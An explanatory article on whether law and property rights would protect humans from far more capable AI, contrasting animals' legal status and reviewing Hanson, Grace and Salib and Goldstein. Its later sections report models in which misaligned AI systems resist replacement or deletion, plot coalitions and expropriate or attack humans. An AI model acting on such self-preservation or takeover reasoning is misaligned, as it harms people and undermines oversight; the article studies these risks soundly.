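# Human law and property as a protection against AI that animals never had

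## The comparison with animals and the reply from law

People concerned with AI safety disagree about whether law and property would protect humans from artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than they are. The question usually comes up in response to an argument about animals. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans in almost every intellectual field, point out that humans already have that advantage over cows and chickens, and that those animals have fared badly as a result. The reply is that humans, unlike animals, own property, can go to court and take part in markets, and that AI systems will start out operating within those same courts and markets.

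### The argument from animals

The argument goes in four steps:

1. Humans are far more capable than other animals, and so can do more or less what they like with them.
2. Many humans care about animals somewhat. They keep pets, give money to protect wildlife and support laws against cruelty.
3. Humans still use animals, or take the land animals live on, wherever it pays well enough.
4. So an AI system that stood as far above humans, and cared about them about as much, might treat them likewise.

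Humans slaughtered 87,896,729,120 land animals in 2024, more than ten for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations food data. That figure excludes fish, which the UN records only by weight. Most of the land animals spend their lives in factory farms, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*. Any concern people feel for the animals has not yet reduced the total, which grew by about 1.85% in a year, roughly twice as fast as the human population.

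Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, gave a one-line version of the comparison at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. He said that humans think they are cleverer than chickens and so do not think chickens deserve rights (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). In research, *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) also uses human treatment of animals as a model of the risk, listing companionship and domestication alongside experiments and meat. "Likewise" in the last step therefore covers outcomes ranging from slaughter to life as a pampered pet.

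Intelligence may not explain how humans treat animals, though. Vox's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* argues that people who went by intelligence would not farm octopuses or keep pigs in cages too small to turn round in. On this view, humans call animals stupid to justify what they already do to them. The comparison with AI still holds, because it depends only on one side having the power and something to gain. Hatred isn't necessary either, since people who clear forest for palm oil are wiping out orangutans without wishing them any harm.

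For humans facing AI, the orangutan is probably a closer parallel than the pig. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) put the animal comparison to Assadi, a writer who also works at the AI company Mechanize. Assadi answered in part that most of the matter humans control lies outside their bodies, so an AI system that wanted resources would gain very little from human bodies compared with everything else humans own. Filan replied that humans need some of those other resources to stay alive. If both are right, the main danger to people is losing land, energy and buildings, which is why property matters so much to the dispute.

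Affection does protect some species. Few people in Western countries, for example, would eat a dog. But in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that a mild wish to preserve something still allows large changes to it. Even devoted conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Similarly, an AI system with a faint liking for humans might keep a version of them that it found more agreeable.

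The analogy cannot yield a probability, because it rests on one case and people disagree about which features of that case matter. Filan framed the choice as one between clever humans dealing with less clever humans and humans dealing with tigers. Someone who starts from the tigers will expect humans to be confined and to lose territory, while someone who starts from unequal humans will notice that the weaker party often keeps its property.

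### The reply

Animals never built legal or property institutions that humans could join in junior roles and later take over. Humans made their law among themselves, and that law treated animals as property.

AI, by contrast, arrived after courts, banks, company registers and title deeds, which already recorded humans as owners. AI systems are starting work within these institutions while people can still sue, regulate the systems or switch them off. If the systems gain power gradually, they will do so while keeping accounts, carrying out contracts and relying on payments under the existing rules of ownership. Supporters of this reply hope that the systems would then follow those rules out of self-interest. The reply's main attraction is that humans would not have to depend on the goodwill of AI systems, which the argument from animals casts doubt on.

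However, AI systems are currently inside the law in roughly the position of the cow. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that the law generally treats them as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own or transfer assets. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that software already concludes trades and negotiates contracts on people's behalf, and that American and similar statutes recognise these deals without recognising the software as a person. A mistake by the software counts as its user's mistake, much as a slip of the pen counts as the writer's. So AI systems work under human rules without owning anything that the rules protect. Some defenders of the reply think this has to change before people can rely on the protection.

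### Property, persons and standing

A property right is a claim to a thing that third parties will enforce. A bear keeps its den for as long as it can keep other bears out. A frail woman of ninety keeps her flat even though almost any burglar could overpower her, because police officers, judges and land registry clerks will take her side. Her right therefore depends on their willingness and power to enforce it. If they changed sides, she would have to defend the flat by force, as the bear defends its den, and she is too frail to do so. Expropriation is the taking of property from its owners without their consent and without full payment.

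Assadi gives two reasons why people have property. It lets them coordinate, since someone who owns a house doesn't have to look for an empty one every evening. It also rewards effort, since a restaurant owner who keeps the profit has a reason to clean the floors. Neither reason involves kindness, but both depend on the assumption that the owners are doing something useful, or at least that somebody is. Filan questions this assumption in the interview.

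Property rests largely on norms rather than legislation. A norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to object when someone doesn't. Econlib's *law is there to make disputants shut up…* (2006) gives the example of a student who leaves a bag on a seat in a crowded cafeteria and goes to fetch lunch. No statute reserves the seat, yet the student expects to find it free. Conversely, people may not expect a written law to be enforced. A driver going five miles an hour over the speed limit on a road where everyone else is going fifteen over would be amazed to get a ticket. Enforcement is any penalty for breaking a rule, from dirty looks to prison. A written rule that nobody enforces protects nobody, and this applies to title deeds as well as speed limits.

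A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, which lets people trade even when they have no particular reason to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use the term "basic private-law rights" for the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm (lawyers call this a tort claim). Companies already have these rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* contrasts them with a much more limited right that humans have granted to certain animals, the right not to suffer needless harm. The paper discusses both as rights that AI systems might be given, but the contrast also applies to people and animals. The law may forbid a farmer to hurt a hen needlessly, but it does not let the hen own property, refuse work or claim damages. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that such rights matter most for human adults, because a person without the freedom to own property, earn an income and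 choose a job has little means of pursuing any goals.

Only a legal person can hold such rights, meaning anyone or anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Chesterman distinguishes natural persons, who qualify by being human, from juridical persons, such as companies, whose status the state confers. Legal personhood does not depend on intelligence. A newborn baby and a company with no staff both qualify, but New York courts refused to treat chimpanzees as persons even though they acknowledged the animals' intelligence. Politics has changed who counts as a legal person over time. Roman law counted slaves as property, and English common law long merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's.

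Chesterman observes that the category of legal persons expands slowly and seldom shrinks, which offers some slight reassurance that humans would remain in it. But humans have always decided who belongs in that category, and Chesterman suspects that the question may one day become whether AI systems will recognise humans.

Having a recognised place in the law is broader than having standing to sue, which is the right to bring a particular case to court. An adult with full legal rights still has no standing to sue over a contract between two strangers. Animals have a limited place in the law, because cruelty statutes forbid people to do certain things to them. But if a farmer breaks such a statute by mistreating a hen, the hen cannot bring the case, and the statute is not enforced unless a human with the authority to act takes it up. A state that wants to protect something non-human more firmly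 can make it a legal person and appoint humans to speak for it, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui River. Humans are recognised as persons and have standing to go to court themselves when someone takes their property.

### Three questions

On paper, humans have the protections listed above, which animals lacked, but it is less clear which of them actually keep humans safe. Humans can also understand an offer, keep a promise and retaliate, and Assadi relies on the first two about as much as on legal status. If humans are protected by their ability to bargain, then their property rights are more a sign that they are safe than a cause of it.

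It is also unclear whether animals fared badly because they lacked legal rights. They also lacked language, money and any means of organised resistance, so their fate alone cannot show that the missing rights were to blame. Humans may have left animals outside the law because they had nothing to gain by including them. If so, humans could face the same exclusion once AI systems had nothing to gain by including them.

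It is unclear whether legal protection would outlast dependence, meaning the need of AI systems for human work, goods, permission or restraint from attack. AI systems now depend heavily on humans, who build their power stations and data centres and staff the police and the courts. That dependence would shrink with obsolescence, the point at which someone's work is no longer worth paying for. People might then live as rentiers, on income from property instead of work. Their position would resemble that of the woman of ninety, except that the officers and judges they rely on might be AI systems. Chesterman notes that licences, liability and penalties all require a state able to compel obedience, and that a superintelligence might escape the state's control. Even if law is what separates a pensioner from a broiler chicken today, it could fail when the enforcers no longer need anything from pensioners.

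The main positions differ mostly over this last point. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2009 post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, compares humans living among far more capable robots to retirees who have chosen a law-abiding country. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, holds that AI systems with property would leave even idle human owners alone, because expropriating those humans would make every other owner less secure. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to provide safety, once AI systems can hold private-law rights and have reason to keep doing business with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, think AI systems could respect one another's property and disregard that of humans, just as people may take a hen's eggs without their neighbours considering them thieves. Chesterman would keep AI systems as tools and property for now,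 without ruling out personhood later. Hinton instead wants developers to give AI systems an attachment to humans like a mother's to her baby, so deep that they would not choose to remove it even if they could rewrite their own code.

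## What the law has given animals

Animals have had some legal protection for two centuries, but they have almost never had private-law rights, such as owning property or suing for harm. Britain made it a crime to beat cattle cruelly in 1822, every American state punishes cruelty to animals, and judges in a few countries have ruled in favour of a particular ape or elephant. People slaughter billions of animals each year, many of them in countries with cruelty laws, which suggests that such laws do little to stop profitable uses of animals.

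### Animals as property

Courts in most English-speaking countries start from the common law, which English judges built up case by case and Britain's former colonies adopted. It divides everything into persons and things, and an animal is a thing. A cow belongs to whoever bred or bought it. A wild animal belongs to nobody until somebody captures it, so in 1805 a New York court awarded a dead fox to the man who killed it rather than the man who had been chasing it. Legislatures have since claimed much of the wildlife for the state. New York owns all the fish, game and protected insects within its borders, except those lawfully held in private hands. DiFiore (2022) pointed this out in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* while explaining why an elephant had no right to liberty.

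The rule also limits what a bereaved owner can claim. If someone carelessly kills a pet dog in Texas, the owner can recover the dog's market value but nothing for grief, under a 2013 ruling described in Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice*. Christopher Berry, who runs the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that litigates for animals, complains there that an owner could recover the sentimental value of a stuffed dog that was a family heirloom.

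Being property sometimes protects an animal, through its owner. In 2018 lawyers for Detroit argued that unlicensed dogs were contraband, so their owners could not sue police officers who shot the dogs. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that officers may not destroy every unlicensed car on the spot. Animals can also benefit when other people defend their own property. Neighbours of noxious pig farms in North Carolina brought nuisance suits, and an appeal judge wrote in 2020 that the neighbours' troubles came directly from the conditions in which the hogs lived. The suits may have helped the hogs, but there would have been no such suits if nobody had lived nearby.

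### What cruelty laws add

Richard Martin, an Irish member of Parliament, secured the British Act of 1822, which covered horses, cows, sheep and similar livestock. Anyone who "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treated one faced a fine of up to five pounds, or up to three months in prison for failing to pay. The Act was new in binding owners as well as strangers. It created no inspectors, so Martin took offenders to court himself. In 1824 he and other campaigners founded the society that became the RSPCA, which hired people to look for cases.

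Modern statutes require more of owners. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, makes it a crime to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering and requires keepers to meet needs such as a suitable diet and place to live. But courts must take account of any lawful purpose for which someone keeps the animal. The ban on unnecessary suffering also does not cover killing an animal in an "appropriate and humane manner", so a farmer can comply with the Act and still send the whole herd to slaughter.

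American law often exempts farming more openly. Congress outlawed crushing, burning, drowning, suffocating and impaling animals in 2019, but Reason notes an exception for "customary and normal" agricultural practices. Under such wording, a method can be exempt because it is common. The main federal animal welfare statute regulates zoos and laboratories but excludes animals raised for food. Hawaii defines an animal as every living creature except a human being. Appeal judges there cited the duty to provide food, water and shelter as an example of the state's concern, but that duty protects only a "pet animal".

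Some newer laws recognise that animals have feelings but give them no legal claim. In 2021 researchers at the London School of Economics reported a realistic possibility that octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain. Sebo's *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* recounts that the British government then included these animals in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act set up a committee to report on whether ministers have considered animals' welfare when making policy, but it gives individual animals nothing directly.

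Countries differ over who may enforce cruelty laws. In England private citizens and charities can prosecute, as Martin did. In the United States police and public prosecutors do most of this work, and they may put human victims first or, in rural areas that rely on factory farms, lack the political will to act. Oregon's Supreme Court has held that an animal can count as the victim of a cruelty offence, but the animal still cannot sue the offender for the cost of its care. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued a neglectful owner in 2018 on behalf of a horse called Justice, whose injuries needed expensive care for life. The state's Court of Appeals rejected the case in 2022 because a horse has no legal capacity to sue.

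### Animals in American courts

Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project has tried to win a single right, the right to liberty, for a few species. It petitions for habeas corpus, an old common-law order that makes whoever is holding a prisoner justify the detention. Someone else can apply on the prisoner's behalf, which matters because a chimpanzee cannot instruct a lawyer. The group argues that chimpanzees and elephants are self-aware and direct their own lives, and so have an interest in liberty similar to the one habeas corpus protects in humans.

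An early appeal concerned Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him on a property in Gloversville, New York. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to widen the meaning of "person", but did not allege that the owner was breaking any statute. All five judges refused. Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, reasoned that society grants rights in exchange for duties, and that a chimpanzee can neither bear legal duties nor answer for its actions. Babies can't either, but Peters replied in a footnote that humans collectively can. This applies the test to the species instead of the individual, and doesn't explain why a baby should benefit from what other humans can do.

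A trial judge who heard a petition for Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at a state university, felt bound by the ruling, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. In 2018 New York's highest court declined to hear a further appeal for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko, although one of its judges, Eugene Fahey, wrote an opinion sympathetic to the group's claims.

That court did hear the case of Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. Happy was the first elephant to pass the mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to find a mark on its own head. The zoo kept her apart from its one other elephant because the two were hostile. The group accepted that the zoo was obeying every welfare law but asked for Happy to go to a sanctuary. It lost five to two in 2022. DiFiore, for the majority, accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that this made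 no difference, since habeas corpus protects humans because they are human. Jenny Rivera, one of the two dissenters, answered that Happy was still confined, however comfortable her confinement.

DiFiore also thought that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact", since farmers, pet owners, police forces and laboratories would all have to defend keeping their animals. Assadi expects a similar concern for secure ownership to protect idle humans. That concern worked against Happy because it protects those who already count as owners, and she was owned.

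In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*. The trial judge had taken the Nonhuman Rights Project's evidence as true, as the procedure required, and so accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. But standing to sue in Colorado requires an injury to a legally protected interest, and the elephants had no such interest in their liberty. The justices read "person" in the state's habeas corpus statute as excluding animals, however sophisticated their minds. They thought the legislature would have said so if it had wanted such a large change.

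Several courts have since agreed:

- **Michigan.** A three-judge panel ruled unanimously against seven chimpanzees in October 2025, and the state's Supreme Court declined to take the case in July 2026. WEMU's *Michigan Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in U.P. zoo* (2026) reports that one justice, Elizabeth Welch, dissented and wanted the court to look further at whether the law should protect other living beings.
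- **Hawaii.** An appeals court ruled against Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at Honolulu Zoo, in January 2026. Hiraoka (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, held that the plain meaning of "person" leaves animals out.
- **Pennsylvania.** An appeals court ruled against five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh zoo on 5 October 2026. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, called them chattels, meaning movable property, and needed only a few lines to say that chattels have no right to habeas corpus.

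The Michigan judges considered a comparison with enslaved people, who had used habeas corpus to win their freedom. Simpson (2025), in *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case*, summarises their answer that slaves had always been persons and the law had wronged them by treating them as property, so freeing them did not extend personhood beyond humans. That is a reasonable reply about chimpanzees, but it is less reassuring for anyone relying on the law to protect humans, because on this account a legal system can treat people as property for generations.

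Hawaii's Supreme Court heard the appeal for the elephants Mari and Vaigai on 9 November 2026 and had not ruled by early December. One justice, Sabrina McKenna, raised concerns about a slippery slope and a flood of petitions, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*. Supporters of the elephants reply in the Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026) that judges made the common law and have a responsibility to adapt it to new knowledge. They also report that campaigners rushed to file a petition to stop Los Angeles Zoo from sending its last two elephants, Billy and Tina, to a zoo in Tulsa, but the elephants were there by the next morning.

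Most of these judges told the campaigners to try the legislature instead. Two of the Hawaii judges, who said they sympathised with the elephants, pointed to the state's cruelty statutes as proof that lawmakers will act. But elephants cannot vote, so legislatures will protect them only as far as human voters care about them.

Judges have been no more generous about property. In 2011 Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, apparently took several pictures of himself with photographer David Slater's unattended camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued Slater for infringing the monkey's copyright. Bea (2018), in *Naruto v. Slater*, followed an earlier case about whales and dolphins in holding that the American constitution did not bar such a suit, but found that the Copyright Act did not allow it. Animals can sue under a federal statute only if it plainly says so, and the Copyright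 Act's references to authors' widows and children, who can inherit, imply that authors are human. The other two judges on the panel agreed that Naruto must lose. Slater had already settled by promising a quarter of the photo's future gross revenue to charities that protect monkeys in Indonesia, according to ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*.

The closest thing to an American victory involved hippos in Colombia. Descended from four that the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar imported, they had multiplied to more than 150. A Colombian lawyer sued to have the government sterilise them instead of killing them. A federal court in Ohio accepted the hippos as "interested persons" in that case, which let their lawyers question two sterilisation experts. Colombia approved the sterilisation plan, but few people could safely operate on five-ton animals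 and progress was slow. In 2024 a Colombian court ordered hunting to resume.

### Animals that won

Argentine judges have gone furthest for individual animals. In 2014 a federal criminal court said that Sandra, an orangutan at Buenos Aires Zoo, was a subject of rights. The following year another judge, Elena Liberatori, called her a non-human person and told the city to improve her conditions. Sandra reached a sanctuary in Florida in 2019. In November 2016, Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in Mendoza's zoo after her companions died, and by the following April Cecilia was in a sanctuary in Brazil. Mauricio said she was not giving Cecilia the rights humans have.

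Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and its Constitutional Court held in 2022 that these extend to individual wild animals. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had lived for 18 years in a librarian's home. Officials seized her in 2019 because keeping her was illegal, and put her in a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian, who did not yet know she had died, petitioned for habeas corpus to get her back. By seven votes to two, the court found that Estrellita's rights had been violated both when she was taken from the forest and when officials ignored her particular needs. It told the government to write rules for future cases. It also said that humans are omnivores and that the law cannot forbid them to eat other animals.

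Pakistan's Islamabad High Court declared in 2020 that animals have a right to live in surroundings that meet their needs. The case concerned Kaavan, an elephant who had spent years in chains and later went to a sanctuary in Cambodia.

Sandra, Cecilia and Kaavan were each moved to a better place under human care, and Estrellita received a judgment after her death. These are real gains, and Cecilia and Kaavan were moved soon after a judge ruled. None of the four received money or land, or a way to return to court without a human willing to take up the case.

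### Money and land held for animals

People can put money in trust for an animal. A trustee legally owns the money and must spend it as the giver directed. Courts once found such trusts awkward because a trust normally needs a beneficiary who can take a dishonest trustee to court. Every American state now has a statute that solves this problem for pets. Typically, the giver or a judge names a human to enforce the trust, the trust ends when the animal dies, and leftover money goes back to people. In 2007, the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left 12 million dollars in trust for her dog, Trouble. A judge cut the sum to 2 million because 12 million was more than a dog could need.

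In *Wildlife as Property Owners* (2020), the American law professor Karen Bradshaw proposes that wild animals should own land through trusts, with human trustees managing each area for all the species living on it. Loss of habitat is a leading cause of extinction, and Bradshaw thinks ownership would ensure that animals' interests are represented when people decide how to use land. She points out that the law already lets companies and infants own property that others manage for them. The proposal would give animals much more than cruelty statutes do, because a developer who wanted the land would have to deal with an owner. Its weakness is that if trustees neglected the land or sold it cheaply, the animals could do nothing unless other humans stepped in.

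### Ownership among animals

Bradshaw also argues that animals had property long before human law did, since many of them mark and defend territories. Biologists have a theory of how this could work without courts. Suppose two animals want a patch worth *V* to either of them, and the loser of a serious fight suffers an injury whose harm, *C*, is greater than *V*. One possible rule is that an animal fights if it was there first and gives way if it arrived second. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this the "bourgeois" strategy. Two animals that follow it never fight each other, and if each is the resident half the time, each gets *V*/2 on average.

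An animal that always fought would do worse among them. It would get *V* as the resident, because the newcomer would give way, but an average of (*V* − *C*)/2 as the newcomer, because the resident would fight back. Its overall average would be 3*V*/4 − *C*/4, which is less than the rule-followers' average of *V*/2 whenever *C* is greater than *V*. If a patch is worth 10 and an injury subtracts 20, followers of the rule average 5 and the constant fighter averages 2.5. An animal that never fought, and split the patch with any newcomer that also did not fight, would average 2.5 too. So once most animals follow the rule, none of them gains by dropping it. In this simple model, the opposite rule, that the newcomer always wins, would be just as stable.

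Nick Davies tested the idea on speckled wood butterflies near Oxford and published the results in 1978. The males hold patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, where they wait for females. When an intruder arrived, the two males spiralled upwards together for a few seconds and the intruder left. Davies then caught a resident, let another male settle in the patch for a few seconds, and released the first one, which lost to the new occupant. When he got two males to settle in one patch without noticing each other, so that both behaved as residents, their contest lasted about ten times as long as usual.

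Later work cast doubt on the result. Wickman and Wiklund (1983) repeated the removal experiment in Sweden and found that former residents often won their patches back. Stutt and Willmer (1998) suggested that residents win because sitting in the sun has warmed them up, while Kemp and Wiklund (2004) suggested that the more aggressive males end up as residents. The butterfly is therefore a doubtful example of a convention. Residents win most contests in many other species too, but often this may be because they are stronger or value the place more.

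Even where animals respect each other's territories, humans never have. A forester who has come to fell the trees ignores a butterfly's claim to a sunlit patch, though other butterflies give it some weight. AI systems, by contrast, are starting work under the rules that protect human property.

The table sets the usual legal position of animals beside that of adult humans.

| | Animals | Adult humans |
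|---|---|---|
| Owning | No; a trustee may hold money for a pet | Yes |
| Suing | Almost never, and only through a human | Yes, in their own name |
| Contracting | No | Yes |
| Voting | No | Most citizens of democracies |
| Making law | No | Yes, as legislators and judges |
| Enforcing law | No; they rely on human prosecutors and charities | Yes, as police, officials and private litigants |

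## The case that shared law would go on protecting humans

The legal powers of adult humans help them only as long as others respect those powers. Several writers have tried to explain why AI systems far more capable than humans might go on respecting them. None of these explanations depends on AI systems being kind, but the writers disagree about whether humans would have to keep doing useful work.

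### Choosing a country to retire in

In 2009 Robin Hanson asked students in his law and economics class what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time were mostly happy to have powerful robots if the robots had the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

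He compared the choice to emigrating. People would want a country that paid for their skills, sold things they liked at low prices, and kept theft and violence in check. Few would look for one whose inhabitants were sickly and dim, or choose by how its people answer surveys about values. Someone retiring abroad would care less about being paid for their skills but just as much about theft.

Hanson argues that while robots are roughly as capable as humans, people should want them to be law-abiding and as able as possible, because such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have little to sell and will mostly need their property left alone. He thinks humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots keep the peace with them through the same law robots use among themselves. He concedes that values still matter in some cases, such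 as when robots can vote to overturn the law or are unhappy enough to revolt.

Hanson's follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, answers a paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers expected disaster from powerful AI with the wrong values. Hanson argues that people have the same reasons to fear robots as to fear foreigners. Strangers are frightening, and they may start wars, steal, or be rich enough to outbid the locals for scarce things such as houses with sea views. Being outbid can be deadly, since most horses could no longer earn their keep when cars replaced them. Hanson suggests that humans save, because modest savings at past interest rates could support many descendants if property stays secure, but this would not help people who have no savings.

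Hanson also recommends that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many alliances include both. This matters because a country can keep its courts working for citizens and still pass a law to rob foreign pensioners. In his comparison, Hanson does not explain what would stop a majority from doing that.

### Why a law-abiding majority might hold together

Katja Grace, the lead author of large surveys of AI researchers' forecasts, at first doubted that law could restrain much more powerful AI, but later partly agreed with Hanson. Grace had reasoned that an AI system should take a human's property whenever the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the human would have produced with it. Grace later objected that this reasoning considers one powerful system facing one human, when there would be many of each.

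Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants from everyone else until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everyone. Grace describes law as a way to avoid this, in which the members of a very large group commit to helping the victim whenever somebody stronger tries to dominate somebody weaker.

The arrangement fails if most of the group, counted by power, changes sides together. Grace gives two reasons why that is difficult, and neither depends on kindness:

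- **Plotting is risky.** The plotters have to win over a majority before loyal members find out. Anyone they approach has a reason to report them, because the group may punish people who keep quiet, and a bigger plot is easier to notice.
- **Success sets a precedent.** Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone expects the next attempt to find more support. Some of those who joined in the first time may be the next victims.

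If the worry about precedent is what deters AI systems from robbing humans, humans would be safer once they owned only a small part of the economy, since there would be less to gain by robbing them. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth, and AI systems take it and divide it among themselves in proportion to what they already have. Each system becomes about 1% richer. If the robbery also gives it more than a 1% chance of losing everything later, its expected loss is greater than its gain. If humans owned a third of all wealth, each system would become 50% richer and could accept a chance of up to one in three.

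Grace accepts that compassion and conformity may be part of what protects people today. The best evidence on law's own effect would come from groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She suspects that even these groups do much better than they would without law, but says she had not looked into it closely. Courts carry out the wills of the dead, who can neither trade nor retaliate, though living heirs have an obvious interest in that.

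Grace thinks the law could hold even when humans have almost no power, if power is spread among many AI systems. Law cannot restrain anyone more powerful than everyone else combined, and three AI systems that were together as powerful as the rest of the world could plot far more easily than millions could.

Grace's main worry is an obvious dividing line between groups, where the law could stop applying. If every AI system already expects the others to side with AI against humans, none of them has to take the risk of recruiting others to a plot. AI systems that robbed humans could also tell themselves that the robbery would stop with humans, because no other boundary was so clear. Grace would therefore like many different kinds of robots and human–machine mixtures, with plenty of trade and friendship between them and humans. On this view, separate legal systems for humans and AI would be a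 terrible idea.

### A game between humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to ask when humans or AI systems would prefer peace. They consider moderately powerful AI systems, which humans cannot reliably control but might still defeat in a fight. These systems are also misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans do not want.

The game starts from current law, under which an AI company owns its systems. If a system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The old system has a reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals once deleted. Police and courts would take the company's side, so the system has a reason to treat humans in general as opponents. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or leave the other alone. The first number in each box is the payoff to the AI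 systems and the second is the payoff to humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI systems alone, the systems get 3,000 by leaving humans alone too and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, the systems get nothing by holding back and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and humans face the same payoffs. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Threatening to punish AI systems for attacking does not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

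### Why animal-style rights would do little

Lawmakers could try giving AI systems protections like those that cruelty laws give animals. A company might then have to keep a system running and leave its goals unchanged, but could still make it work all day without pay. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans choose between exploiting AI systems and leaving them alone, while the systems choose between obeying and attacking. When humans exploit and a system obeys, penalties for mistreatment raise the system's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lower the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500.

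The peace holds with those figures, because the systems prefer 1,500 for obeying to 1,000 for fighting, and humans prefer 3,500 for exploiting to 3,000 for leaving the systems alone. But a small change to the starting figures would end it. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave the systems alone, and the systems would do better to attack, so no amount of protection would produce peace.

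AI systems would also have trouble believing the promise of such rights. Whatever they gained would be a loss to humans, so they would expect humans to withdraw the rights when the losses grew too large. *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites factory farming as evidence of how reluctant people are to grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice. If the systems were growing stronger, humans would have another reason to attack early. Becoming kinder would also put humans in danger, because in this model they are safe only while they exploit the systems.

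### How contracts would change the game

Humans and AI systems could sign a treaty promising not to destroy each other, but nobody could enforce it, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. If no court would enforce that contract, each side would do better to take what the other provided and give nothing back. If the cheated party can sue, both sides deliver and each gains 3 in the model.

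Each trade gains each side 3, while a successful attack gains the attacker 5,000. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

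Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have three private-law rights together: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for harm. The right to make contracts is not enough by itself, because anyone could confiscate what an AI system had earned if it had no property rights. Humans could also threaten to destroy it instead of offering to pay it if it could not sue for harm.

In the model, a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. According to a footnote, dropping this assumption would generally just require more trades, but that holds only if the discount is small enough. If a system values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is better. For trading to be better with these payoffs, the discount has to stay below 0.06% per trade. Billions of quick transactions might meet that condition, but a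 few large deals spread over decades probably would not.

Mutual attack also remains possible. An AI system that expects humans to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so it fights, and the same goes for humans. Each side needs some reason to expect peace. The law could provide one by serving as a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, while humans could still take the systems' work for free, because giving up that advantage would show that humans were sincere.

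They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from humans dealing with other humans, so it's hard to know how far they apply when one side is much more capable.

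### What humans could still sell

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this protection fails if humans have nothing that AI systems want. Humans could sell land and other resources, but once AI systems had bought what they wanted, they would gain nothing from further peace. Long-run safety therefore requires human labour to stay valuable.

Shared law might go on protecting humans even if AI systems did every job better. Economists say that someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less than others to do it. Alice is a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty would take an hour and charge $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her, even though Alice is faster.

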